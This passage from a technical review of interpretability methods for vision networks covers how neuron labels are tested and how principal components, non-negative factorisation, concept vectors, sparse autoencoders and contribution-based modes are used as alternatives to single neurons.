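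To test which scores detect such errors, Oikarinen and colleagues took labels known to be good and either removed half of a label's positive images at random, which makes it too narrow, or doubled its positives by adding random images, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. One score, the share of active images that fit the label, never fell when they added positives. Only five of 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two scores that balance the table's two percentages, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Many others failed because they work poorly for neurons that are rarely active. For a polysemantic neuron, the usual error is a label that is too narrow, such as "snow" for a neuron that responds to snow or dogs.

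In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) criticise the reliance on strongly activating images more generally. They point out that nearly every interpretability method uses such images, including methods that trace how one neuron computes its output from others. A banana detector is useful only if it does not respond to a duck's bill, but strongly activating images do not show what suppresses a neuron. They miss encoded absences for the same reason. The images with the lowest pre-activations do not help much either. In an experiment, people could learn to predict these images from a neuron's top images in the first layer, but not in later layers.

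Hamblin and colleagues propose looking at images that excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time. They multiply gradient by activation for each neuron in an earlier layer, then add up the positive and negative results separately. For a banana detector, a blank wall might give sums of 0 and 0, and a duck's bill 5 and −5.2. Both images leave the detector at zero, but only the duck's bill comes close to activating it, so it helps show where the detector's concept ends. For a curve detector in InceptionV1, some of these "maximally tense" images contained a curve in the right orientation and a conflicting curve elsewhere. Others, in which excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, were harder to interpret.

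Superposition makes such images less reliable. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six numbers, which takes 12 hidden neurons to do exactly. With fewer hidden neurons, an input could send unrelated outputs both positive and negative signals that cancelled out. An image can therefore look tense for a neuron without containing anything relevant to that neuron's concept.

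### Labels made of several concepts

If a one-word label is too narrow or too broad for a neuron, a longer description may fit better. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) combine the concepts in Broden with AND, OR and NOT. They start with single concepts, then repeatedly add one concept to each of the ten best formulas and keep the ten results with the highest IoU. For one neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, "water" had an IoU of 0.14, "water OR river" 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" 0.16.

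For another neuron, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluding football fields, reached 0.17. The neuron detects sports fields in general, and "bullring" was only the closest available label.

Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU across the layer's 512 neurons from 0.059 to 0.099. This is a 68% improvement, but a neuron and its formula still overlap on only about a tenth of the combined area they cover. Another limitation, inherited from Network Dissection, is that the method tries to match only the strongest 0.5% of activations.

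A formula with several ORs can describe one broad concept or several unrelated ones. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts, such as operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. The other 69%, or 88 neurons, had a meaningful combination:

- 50 responded to things that are related in both appearance and meaning, such as skyscrapers, lighthouses and water towers.
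- 28 responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to describe vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
- 10 responded to a special case of a concept, such as water that is not blue.

Oikarinen and Weng use weighted sums instead, because a formula of ANDs and ORs treats a neuron as either on or off. They first estimate the probability that each concept is present in each image, using either existing labels or SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They then look for a few concepts whose weighted probabilities add up to a good prediction of the neuron's activations, both strong and weak, over all images. A concept stays in the description only if it raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02, and no description has more than ten concepts. The description of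 neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. For an image with a 90% chance of containing a snowmobile and a 10% chance of containing a ski, the first two terms would add about 2.8 to the predicted activation.

Such a description makes predictions that anyone can test. Oikarinen and Weng had a second SigLIP model estimate the concepts in 10,000 new images, computed the activation that the description implies, and compared it with the real one. They call this simulation. They also put the simulated activations into the network in place of the real ones and calculated

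$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change in loss with simulated activations}}{\text{average change in loss with the neuron's mean}}$$

where each change counts as positive whichever way the loss moves. A perfect description scores 1, and one that is no better than the mean scores 0. These are the averages for the last stage of ResNet-50:

| Method | Average number of concepts | Correlation | Ablation score |
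|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | one description | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, existing labels | 4.4 | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums are clearly better, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. An ablation score of 0.073 means that replacing a neuron's activations with simulated ones causes about 7% less disruption than replacing them with a constant. Part of the advantage may come from using related models to write and test the descriptions. When a CLIP model tested them instead, the weighted sums' best correlation fell to 0.30, though it remained the highest.

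Poor descriptions, a poor simulator or neurons that have no simple meaning could all produce low scores. Oikarinen and Weng believe that the neurons themselves are a large part of the problem, but their experiment cannot separate these causes. In earlier layers, where correlations were even lower, they partly blame the simulator, which works on whole images and doesn't account for where in the image a neuron is active.

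### Newer tests of neuron labels

A study with human raters doesn't depend on SigLIP as a judge, but checking one label on every validation image would cost about $600. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced this to $0.72 by showing raters 90 images per label, mostly ones likely to affect the correlation, and correcting for the uneven sampling. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept present in one image in 1,000, that would mean about 130 false detections for every correct one, so the researchers combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be present.

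Oikarinen and colleagues tested single-concept labels from five methods on 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last stage of ResNet-50. The average correlation between label and activation ranged from 0.13 to 0.21 when SigLIP supplied the prior estimate, and from 0.12 to 0.18 when it did not. Two recent methods that use large language models to write labels did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the methods' focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which produces labels too specific for the rest of its activation range. The correlations somewhat understate how well the labels fit, because rating errors lower them and a yes-or-no concept cannot match graded activations perfectly, but they are still far lower than the word "detector" suggests.

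Labels also depend on the images used to find them. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as machine learning in reverse: training looks for a network that fits a human concept, and labelling looks for a concept that fits a neuron. They can therefore use standard results about learning from limited data. If n images count towards a score such as accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured score differs from the true one by at most

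$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The share of snowmobile images that activate a neuron must be estimated from snowmobile images alone, and ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class. That gives a margin of error of 0.19 at 95% confidence. A method that searches 1,000 such labels for the best fit has more chances to find one that fits by luck, so δ, the allowed probability of exceeding the margin, must be divided by 1,000, which raises the margin to 0.33. These margins are upper limits, and typical errors are smaller, but they explain why labels for rare concepts need more data.

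Yan and colleagues suggest repeating the search on many random resamples of the images and reporting a set of candidate labels instead of one. They illustrate the danger of mislabeling with a hypothetical chest X-ray model. Its developers believe a neuron detects cloudy areas in the lungs, but the neuron responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. Resampling images from the same hospital would not expose this error, because every sample would contain the markings.

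Two recent methods can miss some of a neuron's meanings. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether a neuron has one meaning or several, based on the 20 images that activate it most strongly. This test would miss a second meaning that causes only weaker activations. *LINE* (2026) refines labels over several rounds with a language model and an image generator, and acknowledges that this process may follow only one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings.

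*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) comes closer to a full test. It measures how strongly a neuron responds to images generated from its label, how well its activations separate those images from random ones, and how closely its activations follow the label on real photographs. The third measure matters most because tests on generated images favour labels that are too narrow. A neuron that detects pets would respond to every generated image of a dog and to few random images, so "dog" would look like a perfect label.

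### What the neuron does to the output

All these scores measure only which images activate a neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish such input-based labels from output-based ones, which describe how the neuron's activation changes the network's answer. A snow neuron might have a weight of 2 for "ski resort" and −1 for "beach". The label "snow" is correct, but nobody could derive either weight from it. Surprisingly, removing the bed neuron described in the previous section harmed the recognition of youth hostels more than that of bedrooms.

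One way to find out what a neuron does is to follow its connections to later neurons. This works well if each neuron has one meaning, because a positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector is easy to interpret. Olah and colleagues explain that the method fails for polysemantic neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them represents 5 × 5 = 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

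Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. If it has a weight of 0.5 to a later neuron that responds to kittens and trucks, that one weight covers six connections. It makes sense for cat faces to support "kitten" and for car fronts to support "truck". But the same weight also makes cat faces support "truck", and other neurons have to cancel that effect. You can't tell from the weight which of the six connections are useful and which are side effects. A path through three neurons with five meanings each has 125 combinations of meanings.

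The problem is smaller for a single photograph. If it shows a car and no cat, only one of the first neuron's meanings applies. But a circuit is supposed to describe how the network works on all images, so every combination of meanings matters.

Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars from windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Someone who had labelled those neurons "dog" from their top images might mistake the car neuron's excitatory connections to them for an error. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research that deals mostly with language models, notes that concepts can also combine nonlinearly, which makes them even harder to separate.

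### Labels that hold up

Some neurons' labels are accurate. The best-documented examples are the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues tested in seven ways. Besides the artificial images described earlier, they looked at photographs that activated the neurons moderately. These generally showed imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle, so the weaker activations reflected weaker matches to the same concept, unlike those of neuron 136. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation gradually fell as that of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

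The curve detectors' connections also support their label, since the neurons they feed into respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Olah and colleagues then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following their account of how the original detectors work. Its behaviour closely resembled that of the originals, which would have been unlikely if the account were wrong.

Success with curves, which are simple shapes, does not guarantee success with neurons for objects. Olah and colleagues nevertheless report, after thousands of hours of study, that most neurons they examined were understandable, though they include some directions other than single neurons. Oikarinen and Weng found neurons whose descriptions predicted their activations with a correlation above 0.9, but only in vision transformers, not in convolutional networks.

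An incomplete label can still be useful. Mu and Andreas used their formulas to choose patches that would activate or inhibit a particular neuron, pasted them into photographs, and changed the network's prediction in the direction that the neuron's class weights implied. Each formula had to name something that changes the neuron's activation, but not everything that does. "Snow" is a good enough label for neuron 136 if the aim is to find snowy photographs. But an engineer who planned to delete the neuron to make a network ignore snow would need to know that it also responds to dogs.

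### Checks for a neuron label

The failures above suggest three checks, which are best done on images that played no part in choosing the label.

1. **Selectivity in both directions.** Most images that activate the neuron should fit the label, and most images that fit the label should activate the neuron. IoU and correlation take both into account.
2. **The full activation range.** The label should predict weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones. A sample from each band of the range is enough to reveal a second meaning like the one in neuron 136.
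3. **Intervention.** Adding the concept to an image should raise the activation, and removing it should lower it. If the label is part of an explanation of a prediction, changing the neuron's activation should also change the class scores as the explanation implies.

Intervention is needed even after the other two checks, because concepts that often appear together in photographs are hard to tell apart by observation. For example, the dogs that weakly activate neuron 136 may be standing in snow, as sled dogs often are. Pasting the same dogs onto grass would test whether the neuron responds to the dogs or the snow. If the activation disappears, "snow" is the better label.

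## Analysing directions, components and circuits instead of neurons

Even the best available descriptions predict only a small part of what most neurons do, possibly because the neuron is the wrong unit to describe. Researchers have proposed instead analysing directions that combine many neurons, parts of a neuron separated by what activates them, and, most recently, patterns in how neurons contribute to the output.

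### Principal components

Principal component analysis takes a large sample of activations from one layer and finds the direction along which they vary most. If a is the list of activations for one image and v is a direction of length 1, the first component is

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\ \text{Var}(v\cdot a)$$

Each component after the first is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all earlier ones, and there are as many components as neurons. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The first component is their sum divided by √2, with a variance of 1.9, and the second is their difference divided by √2, with a variance of 0.1. The first component covers 95% of the total variance, while each neuron alone covers 50%.

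Dey and colleagues (2025) compared components with neurons in every layer of AlexNet. Their first measure of completeness is the share of a layer's variance that the top directions account for. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components account for 80% of the variance, whereas it takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons, out of 4,096, to reach the same share.

No other 42 perpendicular directions can hold more variance than the first 42 components, so individual neurons could not have done better in this comparison. If every neuron had the same variance, 80% would require 3,277 neurons, so the variance is spread almost evenly over the neurons. With such an even spread, the gap can be this large only if many neurons are strongly correlated.

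Their second measure is the accuracy lost when they remove directions one after another. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components did more damage than removing the same number of highest-variance neurons. But removing 42 components from the first fully connected layer takes away 80% of the variance, far more than removing any 42 neurons would. Removing equal amounts of variance would be a fairer test of which directions the network relies on.

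A component's variance is also an imperfect guide to its function. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) trained simple classifiers on the leading components of each block of a residual network. In the deeper half of the network, the classifiers needed components holding only 20% to 40% of the variance to reach 90% of the maximum accuracy, so most of the variance there had little to do with telling classes apart.

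The number of components that seem to matter depends on the threshold and the network. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) kept enough components to explain 95% of the variance, 16 in a ResNet-18 and 14 in a ResNet-34, and accuracy fell by at most 0.06 percentage points. *NISP* (2017) needed 2,234 of the 4,096 components to reach 95% in AlexNet's last layer before the scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single component explained over 90% of the variance in five consecutive layers of a small language model. An 80% threshold would keep only that component, though it could hardly describe everything the layer represents.

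Dey and colleagues also tested whether people can interpret the components. For points along each component or neuron, they found image patches with similar activations to make a strip of pictures that should change gradually from one end to the other. Twenty-two participants saw each strip both in order and shuffled, and had to pick the ordered one. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, especially in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones. The task tested whether people can see a gradual change, which is easier than naming it. Components may also have had an advantage because activations vary more along them, so the pictures at the two ends are likely to differ more.

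### Components depend on the method and the images

Principal components must be perpendicular, even when the directions that represent concepts are not. Suppose a dog produces activations along one direction and a car along another, 60 degrees away, and the two concepts vary independently by equal amounts. The first component then lies halfway between the two directions and holds 75% of the variance. A dog and a car both score 0.87 on it. On the second component, a dog scores 0.5 and a car scores −0.5. Neither component isolates one concept, although together they contain all the information about both.

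The result also depends on the images. If the sample contained many more dogs than cars, the first component would turn towards the dog direction, even though the network had not changed.

In their 2020 paper, Dey and colleagues compared principal components with three alternatives. Independent component analysis searches for directions whose readings are statistically independent and which need not be at right angles. Non-negative matrix factorisation describes activations as sums of parts, with no negative amounts. Locally linear embedding searches for a few coordinates that preserve how each list of activations relates to its nearest neighbours. They built an artificial layer of stripe detectors that differed in three known ways: stripe width, stripe angle, and which side of an edge was dark. Independent component analysis recovered all three, principal components missed the angle, and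 the other two methods recovered none.

In the first layer of InceptionV1, independent component analysis found all seven attributes the researchers expected, while principal component analysis missed two. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, because they judged the results by eye and knew which attributes they were looking for. Still, the two methods produced different components from the same activations, so the fact that an algorithm found a component doesn't show that it is a natural part of the network.

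### Do people understand other directions better?

Non-negative factorisation did much better in a larger study with human participants. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested 80 neurons from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG-16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and factorised that layer's activations for those images:

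$$A \approx Z D^{T}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\ D \ge 0$$

Each row of A lists the activations for one input, each of the ten columns of D is a direction, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each input. They selected the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. In the first experiment, people could answer without finding the pattern that mattered if, for example, one group showed monkeys and the other did not. The researchers therefore matched the kinds of objects in the two groups in the other two experiments, though they report that this only partly solved the problem.

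| Experiment | Neurons | Factorised directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, objects not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, objects matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, objects matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it in about 52% of trials where accuracy was 76.2%, and in about 70% where it was 85.1%. Accuracy rose with layer depth for the directions but showed no significant trend for neurons. The directions mattered to the network's scores at least as much as the neurons did, as measured by gradient times activation.

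The comparison favours the directions because each one represents only the main theme among a neuron's top images, whereas the neuron covers all of its themes. The experiment therefore shows that one part of a neuron is easier to recognise than the whole. Colin and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether a set of directions for the entire layer would be equally clear.

They also measured how closely the directions follow single neurons, using the Hoyer index. For a direction d in a layer of p neurons, the index is

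$$H(d)=\frac{\sqrt{p}-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1}$$

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. The index is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for equal weights on all neurons. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16. In a layer of 256 neurons, these values correspond to equal weights on about 100 and 86 neurons. Colin and colleagues take the lower value as a sign of more superposition in ResNet-50, but directions that lie between the neuron axes without overlapping would lower it too.

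*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* replaces the participants with a formula. The interpretability index of a direction u is the average similarity between the five images with the highest readings along it:

$$\text{II}(u)=\underset{j,k}{\text{mean}}\ \text{sim}(x_j,x_k)$$

The similarity usually comes from LPIPS, which compares how another vision network responds to two images. One method, K-means, sorts the activations into clusters and uses the centre of each as a direction. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, these directions scored highest, ahead of single neurons, principal and independent components, non-negative factorisation and a sparse autoencoder (explained below).

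The index agreed with human judgements only moderately, and mainly in early layers, so the researchers did most of their analysis on one such layer. The advantage over neurons was greatest for similarity in colour and smaller for category. K-means also groups images that produce similar activations, which probably helps it on a test of whether top images look alike. Because the index uses only five images, a direction can score highly even if it responds to something else at lower activations, as random directions can.

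### Concept vectors

Researchers can also start from a polysemantic neuron and look for a direction for each of its meanings. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, did this in a late layer of Inception v3 with 2,048 neurons:

1. Average each neuron's map over all positions, so that every image has a list of 2,048 activations.
2. Select the 100 images that most activate one neuron.
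3. Group images whose lists are close together, using a distance threshold that decides how many groups there are.
4. Discard outliers and groups with fewer than five images, then average the lists in each remaining group. Each average, scaled to length 1, is a concept vector.

Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports and a few net-like patterns. The method gave one vector for apples and one for sports, and dropped the nets because too few images remained. The images with the highest readings along each vector showed only the intended theme. But only 52 of the neuron's top 100 images were left after the last step, so the two vectors do not cover the other 48.

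The number of concepts the method finds depends on the threshold. For neuron 1, which responded to underwater scenes, it found separate vectors for scuba divers and for general scenes such as coral at one threshold, but a single vector for both at a higher one. O'Mahony and colleagues regard this as a useful way to choose the level of detail, but it means the method cannot determine how many concepts a neuron represents.

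In a small test, eight people correctly picked out the image that belonged to a different concept vector from the others every time. They agreed with the researchers' labels 97% of the time. An apple among sports fields is easy to spot, so this is weak evidence that each vector represents only one concept.

The older method, the concept activation vector, starts from a concept instead of a neuron. A researcher collects images of the concept and random other images, trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept's vector. *Explaining Explainability* points out that this direction can be entangled with other concepts.

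For example, suppose most of the images used for "striped" show zebras on grassland, and the fitted direction has a weight of 0.86 on stripes and 0.51 on grassland. To measure how much stripes matter for the class "zebra", the researcher calculates how fast the zebra score rises along this direction. If the network ignores stripes and adds 1 point for each unit of grassland, the score rises by 0.51 per unit along the direction. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses stripes, when it uses only grassland. Adding photographs of striped shirts, and of grassland without zebras, would bring the direction closer to stripes alone.

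Vectors made by averaging have a similar problem. If most of the apples in the sample hang on trees, the average for "apple" includes activations caused by leaves. The average also includes activations that nearly all images share. Concept whitening removes these by subtracting the overall average first.

### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

The vector for "apple" depends on everything in the apple photographs, including things that have no effect on neuron 35. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, avoid this by grouping images according to what caused the neuron's activation. For neuron k, they compute the contribution of each neuron i in the layer below:

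$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

The method calculates each contribution as activation times gradient. This gives a list of contributions for each of the neuron's top 100 images, and K-means divides the lists into a chosen number of groups, usually two. Each group defines a "virtual neuron". To classify a new image, the method computes its contributions and assigns the image to the nearest group.

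Neuron 1028 in one of the ResNets, which responds to vegetation on the horizon, shows why this helps. Some of its top images also contain boats or airplanes, which change the layer's activations and make similar images seem far apart. A boat detector that contributes almost nothing to neuron 1028 has little effect on PURE's groups.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the groups by the distances between their images in CLIP. In ResNet-101, PURE's groups were more compact and better separated than those based on activations, and almost as good as those that DINOv2, a separate vision model, produced from the cropped image patches. This comparison relies on distances in CLIP matching human judgement, which they acknowledge they did not test. K-means returns two groups even when a neuron has only one meaning, so a researcher still has to check whether the groups differ.

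PURE sorts a neuron's images without changing the network. Hesse and colleagues, whose clock and cauliflower neuron was described earlier, instead replace a polysemantic neuron with three new ones. Two are copies of the original, one for each concept, and each copy drops the incoming connections that matter mainly for the other concept. Both copies keep the connections that serve both concepts or neither, so the third neuron has only those connections and subtracts their duplicate contribution.

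Suppose the original neuron adds up the activations of the bar, pale-shape and leaf detectors from the earlier example.

| | Clock | Cauliflower |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, pale shapes, leaves | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Original neuron | 4 | 4 |
| Clock neuron (bars + pale shapes) | 4 | 1 |
| Cauliflower neuron (pale shapes + leaves) | 1 | 4 |
| Residual neuron (pale shapes) | 1 | 1 |
| Clock + cauliflower − residual | 4 | 4 |

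The last row equals the original neuron for any image, as long as the ReLU is applied after the three parts are combined. The network's output therefore doesn't change, and standard tools such as feature visualisation work on the new neurons.

Hesse and colleagues applied this to every neuron their test identified as polysemantic in the last layer of ResNet-50 before the classifier. The two kinds of new neuron averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation on images of their own concept, and −9% and −21% on images of the other concept. The residual was close to zero. The separation was not always complete, as the generated image for the clock neuron still showed faint cauliflower patterns.

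The method handles two concepts at a time and needs class labels to find them, so Hesse and colleagues expect it to work best in late layers. It also assumes that one neuron holds both concepts. If a concept is spread over fifty neurons, splitting them one by one leaves fifty partial detectors of that concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions across a whole layer without labels and can find more directions than there are neurons. It is a small additional network with two steps. The encoder turns the activations a into a longer list of numbers f, called features. The decoder then uses the features to reconstruct the activations:

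$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e), \qquad \hat a=b_d+\sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here d_i is the direction of feature i. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each image with only a few of them. A higher λ gives sparser descriptions but less accurate reconstructions.

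Suppose that a clock activates neurons N1 and N2, and a cauliflower activates N1 and N3. N1 is polysemantic, but each object has its own direction, (1, 1, 0) for the clock and (1, 0, 1) for the cauliflower. An encoder can compute a separate feature for each object by reading the clock from N2 and the cauliflower from N3, ignoring N1. For a photograph with both objects and activations (4, 2, 2), both features are 2, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (1, 0, 1) = (4, 2, 2).

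The penalty also distorts the features. If an image contains a single concept of strength x and the concept's direction has a length of 1, the loss is (x − f)² + λf, which is smallest when

$$f=\max(0,\ x-\lambda/2)$$

With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 2 gets a feature of 1.8, and a concept of strength 0.2 gets one of 0. The description can therefore miss weak signals that the network uses. This matters because some neurons respond to different concepts at low and high activations.

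### What sparse autoencoders found in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. Gorton looked at examples from ten intervals of each feature's activation range to avoid relying only on the images that activated it most. One feature in the second layer detected brightness gradients across its whole range, although the neuron most involved in it had been difficult to classify.

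The curve detectors provided a better-controlled test, because earlier researchers had studied them with artificial curves. The known neurons did not cover every orientation. Gorton repeated the test with the same kind of curves and found some features that closely matched the known neurons and others that responded to curves at the missing orientations. So the layer represented those orientations, but researchers who looked only at neurons had missed them.

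Another neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. In these, the feature that responded to both orientations activated less strongly, while the single-orientation features activated more strongly. This supports the suspicion, but also shows that the features a researcher finds depend on λ.

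Gorton presents the results as examples rather than a systematic test, and does not report how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct the activations. For two of the layers, the autoencoders covered only one branch, a group of neurons with the same filter size. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all branches of a layer together, even the feature most concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. An autoencoder trained on one branch can therefore miss part of a feature and fail to separate concepts that can only be told apart using the other branches.

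In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended this work to later layers. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features for each input instead of penalising all of them. Bozoukov also used the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. These changes address two common failures, large reconstruction errors and features that never become active (dead features). Bozoukov found specialised features in the 5-by-5 branches of all five middle layers examined.

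Independent evidence from other convolutional networks is less favourable to sparse autoencoders. The sparse autoencoder tested in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* had a lower interpretability index than K-means. Colin and colleagues chose non-negative factorisation over sparse autoencoders because autoencoders are sensitive to their settings and can learn directions with negative weights, which point to activations that a layer with ReLUs cannot produce. Hesse and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. If features look interpretable even in an untrained network, their interpretability alone is poor evidence of what training produced.

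### Concepts that need more than one direction

A curve can point any way around a full circle, and a single direction may be too simple to represent this. Suppose a layer represents a curve at angle θ by the point (cos θ, sin θ). A direction at angle φ then gives the reading

$$\cos\theta\cos\varphi+\sin\theta\sin\varphi=\cos(\theta-\varphi)$$

which is highest for curves at φ and falls off gradually on either side. Eight directions would look like eight curve detectors, and sixteen would look like sixteen, although the layer uses one plane in both cases.

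*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that this is what happens in InceptionV1. Its block-sparse featurizer resembles a sparse autoencoder but allows one feature to occupy several dimensions. A single block recovered the full range of curve orientations, whereas neurons and ordinary sparse autoencoder features split that range into pieces. By this account, Gorton's missing detectors do reflect what the layer represents, but their number depends on the method rather than the network.

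The same block also contained a pattern that repeats every 180 degrees, roughly (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). A direction in this part of the block responds equally to two curves with opposite orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* uses this pattern to explain a known family of neurons whose responses repeat every half turn. The pattern might also explain Gorton's double-curve neuron, if that neuron's two orientations are opposite. The neuron would then respond to a single property of curves, and the leftover double feature would not be a mistake.

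### Contributions instead of activations

The methods above mostly describe what activates a direction or neuron. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, analyse each neuron's effect on the output instead. Their method, CODEC, has three steps:

1. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, calculate how much each neuron contributes to the highest class score. The researchers use Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the actual input, and sum the result over all positions of the neuron's map.
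2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the resulting lists of contributions rather than on activations.
3. Interpret each learned direction, called a mode, as a group of neurons that tend to affect the output together.

If c is the list of contributions for one image, the autoencoder computes

$$z_i=\begin{cases} z_{\text{pre},i} & \text{if } z_{\text{pre},i}\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \hat c=Dz, \qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert c-\hat c\rVert^2$$

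where z_pre is the encoder's output, τ is a threshold and the columns of D are the modes, which have no negative weights. There were three times as many modes as neurons.

In ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations in every layer examined, and they became sparser with depth. Melander and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of neurons is relevant to each decision. The other neurons' contributions need not be exactly zero, because the Hoyer index used to measure sparsity also rises when a few large values dominate many small ones.

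In early layers, a neuron that strongly raised the score at some positions also tended to strongly lower it at others. This relationship weakened in deeper layers. A map of activations cannot show whether a neuron raised or lowered the score, because activations after a ReLU are never negative.

The modes corresponded more closely to classes than single neurons or modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues tested the modes by removing neurons, such as the 2% with the most weight in the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow". Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes barely changed. When they kept only those neurons, the network could recognise little besides black widows. Across all classes, modes based on contributions identified the necessary neurons with fewer removals than modes based on activations.

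These removals are stronger evidence than the modes' correlation with classes, because they use the original network. The researchers learned, selected and tested the modes on images from the same validation set, so the results may be worse on new images. But the activation modes had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two kinds of mode is fairer than the absolute results.

The autoencoder reconstructed contributions with an average R² of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for activations, so it missed about 15% of the variation in contributions. The modes also cover only positive contributions to the highest score. The analysis therefore leaves out neurons that lower this score, even if they determine the margin between the top class and the next. The method also worked on a vision transformer, but removing the selected neurons was less effective.

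### Which methods keep the original network

A method can leave the network intact without explaining all of it, so the two properties need separate columns.

| Method | Effect on the network | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All principal components | Same activations in new coordinates | Nothing |
| Leading principal components | Approximates the activations | The remaining variance |
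| Concept vectors | None | Images outside the chosen groups |
| PURE | None | Anything beyond the neuron's top images |
| Rewiring by Hesse and colleagues | New neurons, same output | Further concepts in the same neuron |
| Non-negative factorisation | Approximates the activations | The reconstruction error |
| Sparse autoencoders | Approximate the activations | The reconstruction error |
| CODEC | None | Negative contributions and the reconstruction error |

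Only the full set of components and the rewired network give new units that can be used to compute exactly the same scores. The full set has as many units as the layer has neurons, so it does not make the layer any simpler. Concept whitening belongs in neither group, because it trains a changed network whose scores may differ from the original's.

For the approximate methods, R² does not measure how much the missing part affects the class scores. In the earlier formula for the setter score, 2a − 3b, an error of 0.2 in neuron b changes the score by 0.6, while the same error in a neuron with no weight for the class does not change it. In deeper networks, an error can also switch later neurons on or off, which changes the linear formula that produces the scores. The direct test is to replace a layer's activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and compare the scores with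 the originals.
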